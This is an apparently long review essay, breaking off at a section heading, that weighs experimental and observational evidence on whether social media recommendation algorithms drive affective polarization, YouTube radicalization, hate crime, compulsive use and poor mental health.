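A chronological feed differs from a ranked one in many ways. *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes* (Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues, 2024; published in *Science* in 2025) reports an experiment that changed only the position or number of certain hostile posts. The researchers recruited 1,256 Democrats and Republicans who used X on a computer and whose feeds were at least 5% political. A browser extension sent each person's feed to a language model, which checked political posts for eight attitudes, including hatred of the other party, support for partisan violence and opposition to cooperation between parties. Posts that expressed at least four of these attitudes counted as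 hostile and made up about a tenth of what participants normally saw.

The study ran for ten days in the summer of 2024. The researchers left the feeds alone for the first three days and altered them for the remaining seven. In one experiment, with 727 people, they moved hostile posts so far down that the treated group saw 91% fewer of them than the control group. In the other, with 529 people, they added such posts, and the treated group saw 23% more.

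People rated the opposing party 2.1 degrees warmer on the 100-point scale when they saw fewer hostile posts, and 2.5 degrees colder when they saw more. Piccardi and colleagues compare each change to about three years of the long-term rise in American partisan hostility. Both margins of error only just exclude zero, but chance is a less likely explanation because the two experiments moved people in opposite directions, as the researchers had predicted. Participants also felt less angry and sad while scrolling when they saw fewer hostile posts, and angrier and sadder when they saw more. These emotional effects were gone by the final survey. That survey came the day after the experiment ended, so nobody knows how long the change in warmth lasted.

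The experiment shows that the order of posts can change affective polarization. It doesn't show that X's own ranking makes people more hostile than a chronological feed would, because a chronological feed might contain just as many hostile posts. X's ranking would be at fault only if it favoured hostile posts. In this study, political posts drew more engagement than other posts, so an engagement-based ranker would tend to show more of them. But hostile political posts drew no more engagement than moderate ones, which is in tension with the finding by Rathje and colleagues that people are much more likely to share posts about political opponents.

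### Five alternative rankers over six months

A week is short, and people might get used to a new feed. The Prosocial Ranking Challenge, a competition to design less divisive algorithms, ran for much longer. From September 2024 to February 2025, Stray and colleagues used a browser extension to alter the Facebook, X and Reddit feeds of people who used those sites on a computer. They randomly assigned 9,386 people to the ordinary ranking or to one of five alternatives:

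- One moved up posts and comments with "bridging" qualities, such as curiosity and compassion.
- One did the same and also moved down insults and expressions of outrage.
- One replaced political posts with others that contradicted stereotypes about Democrats and Republicans.
- One replaced them with political posts that a language model predicted both sides would value.
- One added news from 95 credible outlets with a range of political views.

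The five alternatives reduced an index of affective polarization by an average of 0.027 SD, which was significant at the 5% level. An effect of that size would move someone from the middle of the group to the 51st percentile. The gap in warmth between people's own party and the other narrowed by 1.5 degrees, because they felt both warmer towards the other party and cooler towards their own. All five alternatives had an estimated effect in the direction of less polarization, but only the ranker that also moved outrage down (0.042 SD) and the one that added news (0.044 SD) had effects that were significant on their own. The study was too small to establish which of the five worked best.

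Stray and colleagues compare their 1.5-degree change with the 2.1 degrees in Piccardi's experiment and suggest that this kind of research may be producing replicable results. The figures aren't quite comparable, since Piccardi's team measured only warmth towards the other party, but both teams found small changes in the same direction.

Changing the ranking increased time on X by 0.32 minutes a day but reduced it by 0.37 minutes on Facebook and 0.20 on Reddit. The researchers don't know why the effect differed. Their paper's title includes the phrase "without Sacrificing Engagement", which is accurate for X but overstates the results for Facebook and Reddit. If X's ranking had already maximized time spent, outsiders shouldn't have been able to increase that time by changing the ranking for other reasons.

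People reported a slightly worse experience with the new rankers (0.038 SD), mainly because of those that added news or challenged stereotypes. The rankers had no significant effect on well-being, knowledge of the news or support for partisan violence, but trust in other people rose by 1.7 points out of 100. Of the 17,095 people who installed the extension, a little over half stayed long enough to be in the analysis, and the last survey had only 3,739 responses. The researchers found no sign that dropping out had biased the comparison. They could not alter feeds on phones, where most people scroll, so participants probably had little exposure to the new rankers.

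These rankers reduced polarization, whereas the changes at Facebook in 2020 did not. The best guess in the Prosocial Ranking Challenge's *It's Possible to Reduce Polarization without Reducing Engagement* is that the algorithms were different. Nyhan and his co-authors changed whose posts people saw, and their participants saw only slightly less incivility. Piccardi's team and most of the rankers in the challenge selected posts by content and tone. A feed that simply adds more posts from political opponents may add both insults and invitations to talk.

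Even so, the fact that a modified feed reduces hostility doesn't prove that the ordinary feed caused it. Adding good journalism to their feeds may make people less hostile even if their hostility has nothing to do with social media.

### Engagement ranking without a platform's other aims

Commercial feeds combine engagement with company policies, advertising rules and the owner's preferences, so researchers have to build their own ranker to isolate the effect of engagement. Brady and colleagues (2026) did this in *Redesigning algorithms to intervene on social norm misperceptions during a national election*. They used Bluesky, a network similar to X that lets outsiders run their own feeds. For eight weeks around the 2024 election, 2,000 Democrats and Republicans each used one of three feeds. One ranked posts by predicted engagement, another was chronological, and the third gave less weight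 to extreme political users in order to reduce the influence of the loudest users, according to Kellogg Insight's *Can We Take the Doom Out of Scrolling*.

The engagement feed contained 5% more posts that were moralizing, emotional or about conflict between groups than the chronological feed before the election, and 23% more after it. It also had 13–17% more toxic content and, after the election, up to 79% more expressions of moral outrage. No owner's politics can explain these differences, so they are good evidence that predicting engagement is enough to make the posts in a feed angrier. Brady's team also found that only 13.6% of participants ever engaged with a toxic post, and that the most active 5% accounted for three-quarters of that engagement. A ranker trained on such data could promote toxic posts to everyone because a small minority often engages with them.

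The effects on participants were much weaker than those on their feeds. After the election, the engagement feed increased how much dislike people perceived between the parties, by about 4.5 points for dislike of the other side. People can perceive more hostility in the country without feeling more themselves, however. A measure of political sectarianism, which is close to affective polarization, rose slightly but not significantly, and the researchers detected no change in how extreme people's opinions on issues were. The third feed had less contentious content than the engagement feed, and Northwestern University (2026) reports that this did not hurt users' overall experience.

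Burton, Herzog and Lorenz-Spreen (2026), in *Simple changes to content curation algorithms affect the beliefs people form*, did find an effect on issue opinions, but in a much more artificial setting. According to the University of Copenhagen's *Alternative SoMe algorithms can help users form more accurate and less polarized beliefs*, 500 Americans first voted on 72 short posts about six political and social topics. Another 1,000 people then stated their beliefs before and after reading feeds of three posts, which were produced by five ranking methods. The method that favoured posts popular with the reader's own political side led to more polarized and less accurate beliefs than any of the others, and readers rated its posts as more insightful. A method that favoured posts approved by both liberals and conservatives increased agreement in some cases.

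The most polarizing method in this experiment personalized content only by political side. Real recommenders use a person's whole history, which is mostly nonpolitical, and political content made up only about 7% of what a typical Facebook user saw. Participants also answered immediately after reading, when the arguments were freshest. The experiment shows that one-sided selection can shift opinions when everything on the screen is political, but not how often that happens in ordinary use of Instagram.

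### What the null results rule out

The table compares the experiments on the three outcomes. A dash means the sources used here give no separate result, and "degrees" are points on the 100-point warmth scale.

| Experiment | People and length | Issue opinions | Party identity | Affective polarization |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Meta 2020: chronological feed | Over 20,000 each on Facebook and Instagram, 3 months | No significant change | – | No significant change |
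| Meta 2020: no reshares | About 23,000 on Facebook, 3 months | No significant change | – | No significant change |
| Nyhan and colleagues: fewer like-minded sources | 23,377 on Facebook, 3 months | No significant change | – | No significant change |
| Gauthier and colleagues: algorithm switched on | 1,206 on X, 7 weeks | 0.12 SD more conservative | No significant change | No significant change |
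| Gauthier and colleagues: algorithm switched off | 3,759 on X, 7 weeks | No significant change | No significant change | No significant change |
| Piccardi and colleagues: fewer hostile posts | 727 on X, 7 days | – | – | 2.1 degrees warmer to the other party |
| Piccardi and colleagues: more hostile posts | 529 on X, 7 days | – | – | 2.5 degrees colder to the other party |
| Stray and colleagues: five new rankers | 9,386 on Facebook, X and Reddit, 6 months | – | – | 0.027 SD lower |
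| Brady and colleagues: engagement ranking | 2,000 on Bluesky across three feeds, 8 weeks | No detectable change in extremity | – | No significant change in a related measure |
| Burton and colleagues: ranking by own side's approval | 1,000 across five methods, one online experiment | More polarized | – | – |

The null result from Nyhan and colleagues is precise enough to confidently exclude effects of 0.12 SD or more on each of their eight outcomes. For affective polarization, the study could detect an effect of about 0.02 SD in the sample. If like-minded posts had been keeping these people's hostility high from week to week, cutting such posts by a third for three months should have produced a detectable drop. The study is also unlikely to have missed an effect as large as the one in the Prosocial Ranking Challenge, although the two teams used different measures.

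The null results are much weaker evidence about the effects of years of earlier use. Nyhan and colleagues state that their design can't capture those effects. They also warn that more like-minded content might increase polarization even if less of it doesn't reduce it, which they chose not to test for ethical reasons. Gauthier's team did test what happens when people start using a ranked feed, and found that their opinions on issues shifted. The Meta studies also took place during a bitter presidential campaign, when people's views may be especially hard to shift. In every experiment on a live platform, most of the participants' friends and the people whose posts they read still had their usual feeds, so none of the results measures the effect of changing an algorithm for everyone.

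These experiments count against part of Russell's strong version, his claim that recommenders push people towards the extremes. Neither Facebook's nor X's ranked feed made people measurably more hostile to the other side than a chronological feed did. The one clear effect of a platform's own ranking on political opinions was a modest shift in one direction.

An average can also hide rare but serious cases. Suppose a feed turned one user in a thousand into an extremist, shifting that person's views by two standard deviations. The average would move by only 0.002 standard deviations, far too little for any of these experiments to detect, yet a hundred million users would include 100,000 new extremists. Finding them requires other kinds of evidence, such as experiments on YouTube's recommendations and studies of people who went on to commit violence.

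## Radicalization and violence

A recommender could push a few people into extremism even if it doesn't change the average user's politics, and this would be the most serious way for it to change what people believe. Most research on this concerns YouTube. In 2018 the sociologist Zeynep Tufekci wrote in the New York Times that YouTube "may be one of the most powerful radicalizing instruments of the 21st century". She thought its algorithm recommended more extreme videos on any subject, so that even videos about jogging led to videos about ultramarathons.

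### The rabbit hole claim

The "rabbit hole" claim is that the algorithm, rather than the user's own searches or subscriptions, moves a person step by step to more extreme material. *Short-term exposure to filter-bubble recommendation systems has limited polarization effects* (Liu, Hu and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes this from a filter bubble, in which a recommender keeps supplying the kind of material someone already watches without making it more intense. For example, someone who searches for a white nationalist's channel and then gets more videos like his is in a filter bubble, while someone who starts with weightlifting videos and reaches the same channel by clicking on suggestions has gone down a rabbit hole.

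The psychologists Clark McCauley and Sophia Moskalenko define radicalization as a change in beliefs, feelings and behaviour that increasingly justifies violence between groups. By this definition, a recommender radicalizes people only if it leads them to extreme videos and those videos then change them in this way. Most studies cover only part of this process.

### Comment trails and logged-out crawls

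*Auditing Radicalization Pathways on YouTube* (Horta Ribeiro, Ottoni et al., 2019) was the first large attempt to measure radicalization on the platform. The researchers sorted channels into groups of increasing extremity. The "Intellectual Dark Web" consisted of academics and podcast hosts who discussed controversial subjects, the "Alt-lite" entertained white supremacist ideas while disowning them, and the "Alt-right" promoted them openly. The researchers then tracked users through more than 72 million comments.

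Among people who had commented only on the two milder groups' videos in 2017 and whom the researchers could still trace, about 12% (more than 60,000 people) went on to comment on Alt-right videos. The rate was less than half as high among people who had commented only on large media channels. About 40% of the people who commented on Alt-right videos in 2018 had previously commented only on the milder groups' videos.

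These trails show that people moved, but not why. A viewer might have followed a link from another site, or followed a guest from one show to another. Some comments also object to the videos they appear under. Alt-right channels published nearly four-fifths of their videos from 2016 onwards, so earlier viewers had much less Alt-right material to comment on.

To examine the algorithm, the researchers collected over 2 million recommendations between May and July 2019 and simulated a user who clicked on them at random. Starting from an Alt-lite channel and following YouTube's channel recommendations, this user reached an Alt-right channel within five steps about once in 25 attempts. With video recommendations, this happened about once in 2,000 attempts. The video figure is probably too high, because the simulation ignored the three-quarters or more of video recommendations that led to channels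 outside the study.

The crawl used no viewing history, so it could not detect whether the recommender learned a person's leanings and catered to them. Horta Ribeiro and his co-authors acknowledge that this makes it hard to say what part the recommender played in the migration they found. Mark Ledwich and Anna Zaitsev ran a similar logged-out crawl in 2019 and concluded that YouTube steered viewers towards mainstream channels, but their study has the same weakness. *Systematic review*, a 2022 survey of research on YouTube's recommendations, found that most studies had ignored personalization and only two had used a browser plug-in to follow real users.

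### Audits with automated accounts

Haroon and colleagues built up viewing histories on 100,000 automated YouTube accounts, then recorded what the site recommended to them. According to Liu and colleagues' summary of the results, the algorithm directed right-wing accounts to extreme content, and recommendations became slightly more extreme as an account kept following them. *YouTube's recommendation algorithm is left-leaning in the United States* (2023) used 360 accounts in six political groups, from far left to far right, and found that recommendations drew accounts away from both extremes, but more strongly from the far right. Brown and colleagues had real people click through recommendations by a fixed rule and found that the recommendations leaned towards the centre-right for everyone. These studies disagree about YouTube's political slant, but none found a sharp move towards extreme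 content.

Newer audits of other platforms have mostly measured partisanship. Ibrahim, Jang and colleagues (2026), in *Systematic partisan content skews in TikTok during the 2024 US elections*, ran 323 automated accounts on TikTok over 27 weeks. Most accounts first watched up to 400 Democratic or Republican videos, then spent six days on the For You feed. Republican accounts received about 11.5% more content that matched their side than Democratic accounts did. Democratic accounts saw more from the opposing side, mainly attacks on Democrats. Engagement with the videos did not explain the difference, and the researchers could not determine what did.

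Over a single account's week, TikTok's political recommendations jumped after the initial training and then declined as the account watched more, though they stayed above the level for untrained accounts. That decline is the opposite of what the rabbit hole claim predicts. But the accounts didn't choose what to watch, so they gave TikTok none of the signals an eager viewer would. Political videos such as attacks on Kamala Harris are also not extremist material, and the researchers could classify only the roughly one quarter of recommended videos that had transcripts.

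For *Auditing Political Exposure Bias* (2025), Jinyi Ye, Luca Luceri and Emilio Ferrara used 120 automated accounts on X before the same election. New accounts received a right-leaning feed by default. Accounts with a political leaning saw more from their own side, which is closer to a filter bubble than to a rabbit hole.

*8%–10% of algorithmic recommendations are 'bad', but…* (Hilbert, Thakur and colleagues, 2023) combined 151 audits from 33 studies of YouTube, search engines, TikTok and other services. "Bad" meant potentially harmful, which covered misinformation, discrimination and content unsafe for children as well as political extremism. On average, about 10% of recommendations were bad, or 9% without three outliers, and the median audit found 5.9%. These figures are not estimates of what an ordinary user sees, because auditors look where they expect to find harmful content, and some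 searched for terms such as "flat earth".

The meta-analysis also found that bad content led to more bad content 10.5% of the time, while good content led to bad content 3.3% of the time. This difference was significant only after the researchers dropped four audits from one study of children's videos. Bad content led to good recommendations 14.6% of the time, somewhat more often than it led to more bad content. The researchers state that they measured exposure to risk, not harm.

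### What real viewers watched

Browsing records show the behavior of real people rather than programmed accounts. *Subscriptions and external links help drive resentful users to alternative and extremist YouTube channels* (Chen, Nyhan and colleagues, 2023) recorded the videos that 1,181 Americans watched and the recommendations YouTube showed them between July and December 2020. It counted two kinds of channel as potentially harmful, "extremist" and the milder "alternative", and defined a rabbit hole by four conditions. The table shows how much viewing remained with each added condition.

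| Condition added | Share of all video visits | Share of participants |
|---|---|---|
| The person followed a recommendation to an alternative or extremist video | 0.17% | 7.3% |
| The video came from a more extreme type of channel than the one before | 0.07% | 5.4% |
| The person did not subscribe to the new channel | 0.02% | 4.7% |
| The person did not subscribe to any channel of the new type | 0.01% | 3.0% |

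Only 1.0% of participants reached an extremist channel in this way. About half of all views of alternative and extremist videos came from links outside YouTube, and long sessions on the site did not lead to more of these views.

The researchers treat these figures as lower bounds. The browser extension did not record viewing on phones, and people with extreme views may have been reluctant to install it. The last condition also lowers the count, because someone who follows a recommendation to an alternative channel, subscribes, and then clicks through to a dozen more like it would count only once.

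Chandio and Nithyanand (2026), in *Examining the Role of YouTube Production and Consumption Dynamics*, looked for changes in belief as well as viewing. They surveyed 1,100 Americans in August 2021 and again a year later, asking whether they would support illegal or violent action on issues such as abortion and immigration. They compared the YouTube histories of 52 people whose answers became much more extreme with those of 286 people whose answers changed little. The language in the videos the first group watched contained 6.8% more anger and 13% more grievance.

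This is an association, and it fits the rabbit hole claim poorly. The people who became more extreme watched less angry material as the year went on, and the channels they favoured were mostly news channels, including CNN, Fox and MSNBC. The study had no data on recommendations. The more extreme group had only 52 people, so a few careless survey answers could affect the result. The study does suggest that someone can become more willing to excuse violence without ever watching fringe YouTube channels.

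Chandio and Nithyanand also compared the timing of what channels published with the timing of what people watched. In the more extreme group, a rise in angry videos predicted a rise in angry viewing about three days later, and angry viewing also predicted more angry videos. Ranking could drive this loop, since channels compete for recommendations, but a similar loop could arise without a recommender, as when a newspaper learns from its sales figures that angry stories sell.

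### Separating choice from recommendation

Viewing records can't show what someone would have watched if they had left every choice to the algorithm. Hosseinmardi, Ghasemian and colleagues (2023) studied this in *Causally estimating the effect of YouTube's recommender system using counterfactual bots*, with automated accounts that began by copying real users' viewing. They took the viewing histories of 125 people from a large American panel and deliberately included many heavy viewers of far-right videos, because such viewers are rare. For each person, four accounts watched the same 60 videos from that person's history, so that YouTube had the same information about all four. One account then watched the next 60 videos the person had watched, while the other three followed recommendations by simple rules, such as always taking the top suggestion.

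The accounts that followed recommendations ended up watching less partisan content than the accounts that copied real people's viewing. The gap was small for centrists and largest for the heaviest far-right viewers. Bursts of far-right viewing did not lead to a run of more extreme recommendations either. In another experiment, accounts with a far-right history switched to moderate videos. The suggestions beside the video stopped reflecting the old preference within about 30 videos, but the homepage still showed a few far-right videos after 90.

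Hosseinmardi and colleagues conclude that users' preferences mostly determine what they watch and that the recommender, if anything, makes their viewing more moderate. This is strong evidence that the algorithm doesn't push passive viewers toward extreme videos, but weaker evidence about viewers who choose among its recommendations. If a sidebar contains one extreme video among thirty, an account choosing at random will usually miss it, while a person drawn to such videos will click on it. The real person's 60 later videos may have included many recommendations chosen this way, so what the researchers call preference is partly a response to what YouTube offered. The experiment compares real viewing with blindly following the recommender, so it doesn't show what people would watch on YouTube without one.

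Automated accounts also have no opinions to change, so studies that rely on them can't test whether recommendations change people's views. Liu and colleagues tested this by building a site that looked like YouTube and running four experiments with 8,883 people and more than 130,000 manipulated recommendations. In the first three experiments, participants watched a video about gun control or the minimum wage, then chose each next video from four recommendations, watching up to five videos in all. For some participants, three of the four recommendations took the same side as the video they had just watched, while for the others the recommendations were evenly split between the two sides.

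The slanted recommendations changed what people watched but barely changed their opinions. Among conservatives, the share of liberal videos chosen was 12 percentage points lower for those who received slanted recommendations than for those who received balanced ones. The two significant effects on policy views, both in the third experiment, were shifts of 0.03 and 0.05 in a conservative direction on a scale from 0 to 1. The researchers found no significant effect in most comparisons, although each of these experiments could reliably detect an effect of between 0.02 and 0.04.

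The fourth experiment directly tested the "rabbit hole" effect. Participants watched a fixed series of videos about the minimum wage that either stayed equally extreme or became more so. The escalation made no detectable difference. Whether the series was liberal or conservative did modestly affect moderates, so the videos could persuade people and the survey could detect it. The researchers also examined YouTube's actual recommendations on these subjects and found that extreme videos led to slightly less extreme ones.

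Participants in these experiments watched for an average of 23 minutes. The researchers rejected topics such as white nationalism for ethical reasons, and a person's view of the minimum wage is very different from a willingness to hurt anyone. They say they can't rule out effects from years of viewing or effects on a small, susceptible group. But their results make it unlikely that the system radicalizes people in large numbers and on almost any subject, as Tufekci described.

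### The missing years before 2019

In January 2019, YouTube announced that it would recommend less "borderline" content, meaning videos that come close to breaking its rules. It later claimed this had halved the time people spent watching such videos through recommendations, and cut it by 70% for channels they didn't subscribe to. Nobody outside the company has been able to check those figures.

Almost all the direct evidence about recommendations comes from after YouTube changed its recommender system. Even Horta Ribeiro's crawl began four months after the announcement. Hosseinmardi and colleagues point out that testing the older system is impossible because it would require recreating YouTube as it was. In later data, the older system's effects may also look like users' own choices. If YouTube led someone to an extremist channel in 2017 and they subscribed, Chen and colleagues would have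 recorded them in 2020 as a subscriber watching what they had chosen.

In a separate study of the earlier period, Hosseinmardi's team used browsing records from 2016 to 2019 and found that people's viewing of radical videos did not, on average, increase over time or during a session. Between 36% and 39% of views of alternative and extreme videos came from another YouTube video, and a similar share came from outside the site. But the records didn't include the recommendations people saw and ignored.

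YouTube's own claims partly support its critics. If a change to the ranking halved the viewing of borderline videos through recommendations, the old ranking had been producing twice as much of it. The critics of 2018 may have been right that the algorithm promoted a lot of bad material but wrong about how many people it radicalized. Liu and colleagues tried to account for the change in ranking by making their recommendations more slanted than YouTube's current ones, but a short experiment can't reproduce the effects of using the old site for years.

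### A small group already inclined to extremism

The average user and the person most at risk have very different experiences. In Chen's sample, 0.6% of participants, or roughly seven people, accounted for 80% of the time spent on extremist channels. People who saw an extremist video but subscribed to no extremist channel spent, on average, less than three seconds a week watching such videos. Those who watched a lot of alternative and extremist videos tended to have expressed hostility towards women in a survey two years earlier.

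The recommender regularly suggests more extremist videos to people who already watch them. When participants watched an extremist video, 54% of the recommendations beside it were for other extremist or alternative videos. This may help keep people in a movement they might otherwise have left, although no study has measured that. It is a filter bubble as Liu and colleagues use the term, and a filter bubble can be harmful even if the recommender doesn't lead viewers down a rabbit hole.

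On a site of this size, the 1% of participants who reached an extremist channel through a rabbit hole would correspond to about 2.5 million American adults in five months. Most of them probably watched very little, but if the videos converted even one in a thousand, there would be 2,500 new extremists.

In 2020 the Wall Street Journal reported on a 2016 internal Facebook presentation in which a company researcher reported finding extremist content in over a third of large German political groups. According to the presentation, 64% of people who joined extremist groups did so through Facebook's own recommendation tools, and "our recommendation systems grow the problem". That figure doesn't show how many of them would have found the groups anyway. Still, joining a group is a bigger commitment than watching a video, and it puts people in regular contact with others who share their views.

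Individual cases are harder to interpret. The man who murdered 51 people at two mosques in Christchurch in 2019 told New Zealand's royal commission that YouTube had been a far more significant source of information and inspiration for him than extreme right-wing sites. His account is evidence that videos on YouTube influenced him, but it doesn't establish whether he searched for them or YouTube recommended them.

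### Myanmar

In August 2017, Myanmar's army began a campaign of killing, rape and arson against the Rohingya, a mostly Muslim minority, and more than 700,000 people fled to Bangladesh. For years before that, soldiers, politicians and nationalist monks had used Facebook to spread hatred of the Rohingya. Investigators agree that Facebook played a part, but they differ on whether its ranking of posts was to blame.

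The UN's Independent International Fact-Finding Mission on Myanmar reported in 2018 that Facebook had been a "useful instrument" for people spreading hate, in a country where most users thought of it as the internet. It called the company's response slow and ineffective. The mission did not settle how far posts and messages had led to violence, and said this still needed independent examination. It mainly criticized Facebook for hosting the material and failing to remove it.

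Facebook had commissioned a review from the consultancy BSR, which published its findings later that year. BSR likewise concluded that people had used the platform to spread hate and that posts were linked to violence offline. Most of its advice was about enforcing content rules, and it stressed that Facebook alone could not fix the country's human rights situation. Facebook accepted that it had not done enough to prevent people from using its platform to incite violence.

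In *The Social Atrocity* (2022), Amnesty International argued that Meta's algorithms actively amplified hatred of the Rohingya because such posts drew engagement, and that this substantially contributed to the atrocities against them. Amnesty relied partly on documents leaked by Frances Haugen. According to one of them, over 70% of the views of a video of U Wirathu, a monk known for inciting hatred of Muslims, came from Facebook's automatic suggestions of what to watch next.

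That document is good evidence that the recommender could spread this kind of material to people who hadn't looked for it. Much of Amnesty's other internal evidence describes how Facebook worked in general, and nobody has published an estimate of how far the same posts would have spread in Myanmar without ranking. Some would have spread widely anyway. Facebook found in 2018 that the military had been running pages that posed as independent news and entertainment, and their followers would have received the posts in a chronological feed too. The army also planned and carried out the campaign itself. The feed most likely contributed by making the public more hostile to the Rohingya and more willing to accept what the army did, an effect that is serious but very hard to measure.

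### Hate crime and access to social media

Economists have found firmer evidence that social media can increase violence. In *Fanning the Flames of Hate* (2021), Karsten Müller and Carlo Schwarz studied attacks on refugees in Germany. When anti-refugee posts on Facebook increased, attacks rose more in towns where more people used Facebook than in otherwise similar towns. During major Facebook and internet outages, that link largely disappeared. Because the outages were unrelated to local attitudes toward refugees, this is good evidence that access to Facebook contributed to the attacks.

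Evidence from social network outages doesn't isolate the effect of the recommender, because an outage takes away private messages, group pages and the means of arranging to meet as well as the ranked feed. Rumours on messaging apps that don't rank content have also led to killings. To separate the effect of ranking from that of access, researchers would have to compare towns where people had the same network but different feeds.

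*From Hashtag to Hate Crime* (2023), Müller and Schwarz's later study of the United States, found that anti-Muslim hate crimes rose more in counties with heavy Twitter use after Donald Trump began his presidential campaign in June 2015. Twitter still showed posts in chronological order then and didn't introduce a ranked timeline until 2016, so ranking can't explain the earliest part of any such effect.

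*Social Media and Xenophobia* (Leonardo Bursztyn and colleagues, 2019) used the chance spread of the social network VKontakte across Russian cities to study its effect on hate crime. The network reached some cities early because its founder's fellow students came from them. More use of the network led to more ethnic hate crime, but only in cities where nationalist feeling had been strong before it arrived. The effect was larger for crimes with several attackers, which suggests that the network helped people with similar hatreds find one another. A recommender that suggests friends and groups could speed this up, but people can also find one another by searching.

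## Compulsive use and mental health

Sam Altman's version of the argument, that feeds keep people scrolling when they would rather stop, requires less evidence than Russell's. In 2026, juries, state governments and the European Commission acted on complaints of this kind, and most of them described the problem in terms of addiction. That term covers several conditions, and the evidence is much stronger for some than for others.

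### Addiction, habit and self-control

Psychiatrists reserve "addiction" for a disorder in which someone can't stop a behaviour that is seriously damaging their life. The American Psychiatric Association's diagnostic manual classifies gambling disorder as a behavioural addiction, and the World Health Organization also recognizes gaming disorder. Neither body lists social media addiction as a diagnosis.

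Someone who checks Instagram in every queue soon does so out of ordinary habit, without deciding to, and may not mind. People have a self-control problem when they do something other than what they would have chosen in advance, such as spending an hour on TikTok after planning to spend ten minutes. Compulsive use is use that people continue against their own considered wishes. It involves a failure of self-control but not necessarily a disorder.

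Estimates of how common compulsive use is depend heavily on the definition. Ian Anderson and Wendy Wood surveyed 380 American Instagram users for *Overestimates of social media addiction are common but costly* (2025). About 18% agreed at least somewhat that they were addicted, but only 2% reported symptoms that put them at risk of addiction. Anderson and Wood think most of the others who felt addicted had strong habits rather than an addiction.

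Facebook's own researchers have produced both low and high figures for compulsive use. In a 2019 paper, three of them estimated that at most 3.1% of American users had trouble controlling their use and also suffered serious harm to their sleep, work or relationships. An internal survey that the Wall Street Journal described in 2021 found that about one user in eight reported compulsive use that affected these parts of their lives. Even a low rate would mean many people are affected, since 2% of a billion users is 20 million.

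### How much use comes from self-control problems

The best measurement comes from *Digital Addiction* (Allcott, Gentzkow and Song, 2021). In spring 2020, the economists had about 2,000 American adults install an Android app that recorded their time on Facebook, Instagram, Twitter, Snapchat, YouTube and web browsers. The total was around two and a half hours a day.

One randomly chosen group could earn $2.50 for every hour they cut from their time on the apps over about three weeks. They cut it by 56 minutes a day, or 39%. After the payments stopped, they still used the apps 19 minutes a day less than the control group over the next three weeks, and 12 minutes less over the three weeks after that. This is evidence of habit, because people without habits would have returned to their earlier use as soon as the payments stopped.

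Another group got no money but could set their own daily limits, with any change taking effect the next day. Someone with perfect self-control would not need such a limit. This group's use fell by 22 minutes a day, or 16%, over 12 weeks. The economists also found that people paid little attention to habit formation and only partly recognized their own self-control problems.

To estimate how much use comes from those problems, the economists built a model in which temptation works like a temporary discount on the next hour of scrolling. The payments showed how strongly people respond to a known price, and the limits helped show the size of the discount. The model predicts that if the discount disappeared and the habits it had built faded, use would fall by 31%, or roughly three-quarters of an hour a day. That is about twice the fall the limits produced, which is plausible because people could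 loosen their limits and underestimated their own temptation.

The participants seemed to benefit from cutting down. According to Technology Decisions' *Digital addiction is real*, they reported being less likely to lose sleep, procrastinate on their phones, or use them as a distraction from anxiety.

The economists now describe their result more boldly. The summary of *Digital addiction*, a policy brief by Allcott, Gentzkow and Song (2026), attributes about a third of social media use to "digital addiction". But the underlying estimate of 31% includes the extra time of someone who scrolls for 15 minutes longer than planned every evening, which a doctor would not call an addiction. The estimate also includes web browsing, and it comes from adults who volunteered for a study during the first months of the pandemic.

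This experiment supports Altman's claim that people use these apps more than they want to. It doesn't show that recommenders are the reason, because everyone kept the same feeds. The best evidence on that comes from the 2020 election study, in which replacing the ranked feeds on Facebook and Instagram with chronological ones cut the time people spent there by about a fifth. So ranking keeps people on the apps longer, but they might regret the extra time, be glad of it, or feel some of both. A researcher could find out more by offering self-set limits to people on both kinds of feed and seeing which group wanted them more.

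### Experiments that pay people to leave

Wasting time on social media doesn't necessarily harm mental health, so the claim about health needs separate evidence. *The Welfare Effects of Social Media* (2020), by Allcott, Gentzkow and others, reports the effects of paying people to deactivate Facebook for the four weeks before the 2018 US midterm elections. This freed about an hour a day, some of which they spent with friends and family. Their reported well-being rose by 0.09 standard deviations, and they continued to use Facebook less after the experiment.

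In the much larger deactivation experiment of 2020, which found almost no effect on polarization, participants also reported their emotions. Those who left Facebook for six weeks scored 0.060 SD better on an index of happiness, depression and anxiety than those who left for one week. For Instagram, the improvement was 0.041 SD. The Facebook benefit seemed to come mainly from people over 35 and the Instagram benefit from women under 25, but these comparisons were exploratory.

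Reviews that pool such experiments disagree. The psychologist Christopher Ferguson combined 27 of them and found an average effect that he couldn't distinguish from zero. The social psychologist Jonathan Haidt and his colleague Zach Rausch objected that Ferguson had mixed very short experiments, in which people may be suffering from withdrawal, with longer ones that tended to show a benefit. Two meta-analyses from 2025 also reached different results. Lemahieu and colleagues combined ten studies of complete abstinence, with 4,674 participants, and found no significant effect on mood or life satisfaction. Burnell and colleagues combined randomized trials of restricting social media and found a small benefit.

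In all these experiments, people know whether they have given up Facebook, so someone who expects a break to help may report that it did. There is also a bias in the other direction, because a person who leaves alone may miss out on what friends are arranging there. Leaving also removes everything at once, including private messages, notifications, like counts, adverts and other people's holiday photos, so an improvement in mood is weak evidence that the ranking in particular does harm.

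### Facebook before it had a feed

*Social Media and Mental Health* (Braghieri, Levy and Makarin, 2022), the most influential study of the subject, examines Facebook when it had virtually no recommender system. Facebook opened to American colleges in stages from 2004, so the study compares students at colleges that already had it with students at colleges that did not. It uses a long-running national survey of student health to measure how each college's results changed when Facebook arrived. This method, called difference-in-differences, removes the effect of any fixed difference between colleges. It also removes the effect of any national trend, provided that all the colleges would otherwise have followed the same one.

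Facebook's arrival worsened an index of students' mental health by about 0.085 standard deviations, which the economists estimated was roughly a fifth of the effect of losing a job. Students also became more likely to report that poor mental health had harmed their academic work. Summaries for the public disagree about particular conditions. For example, *Using social media may be hazardous to your mental health* (Todesco, 2022) gives a 12% increase in generalized anxiety disorder, while MIT's business school has reported a 20% increase in anxiety.

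The assumption about trends may not hold, because Facebook began at Harvard and reached less selective colleges later. Students' mental health might have been changing differently at the two kinds of college anyway. Still, the design is much stronger than a comparison of heavy and light users.

Its bearing on today's apps is less clear. *thefacebook and mental health trends* (2023) points out that Facebook at the time had profiles and friend lists but no feed and no general photo sharing. Facebook introduced its News Feed in September 2006, after the site had spread through the colleges. Braghieri and his co-authors think the likely cause was that students compared themselves unfavourably with others, and a list of classmates' profiles was apparently enough to prompt this.

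The study is therefore evidence that social media can harm mental health even without ranking. A modern feed may make social comparison worse by finding the most enviable photographs, or ease it by replacing classmates' posts with strangers' cooking videos. We can't determine which from the study, because it covers Facebook in 2005.

### The dispute over teenagers

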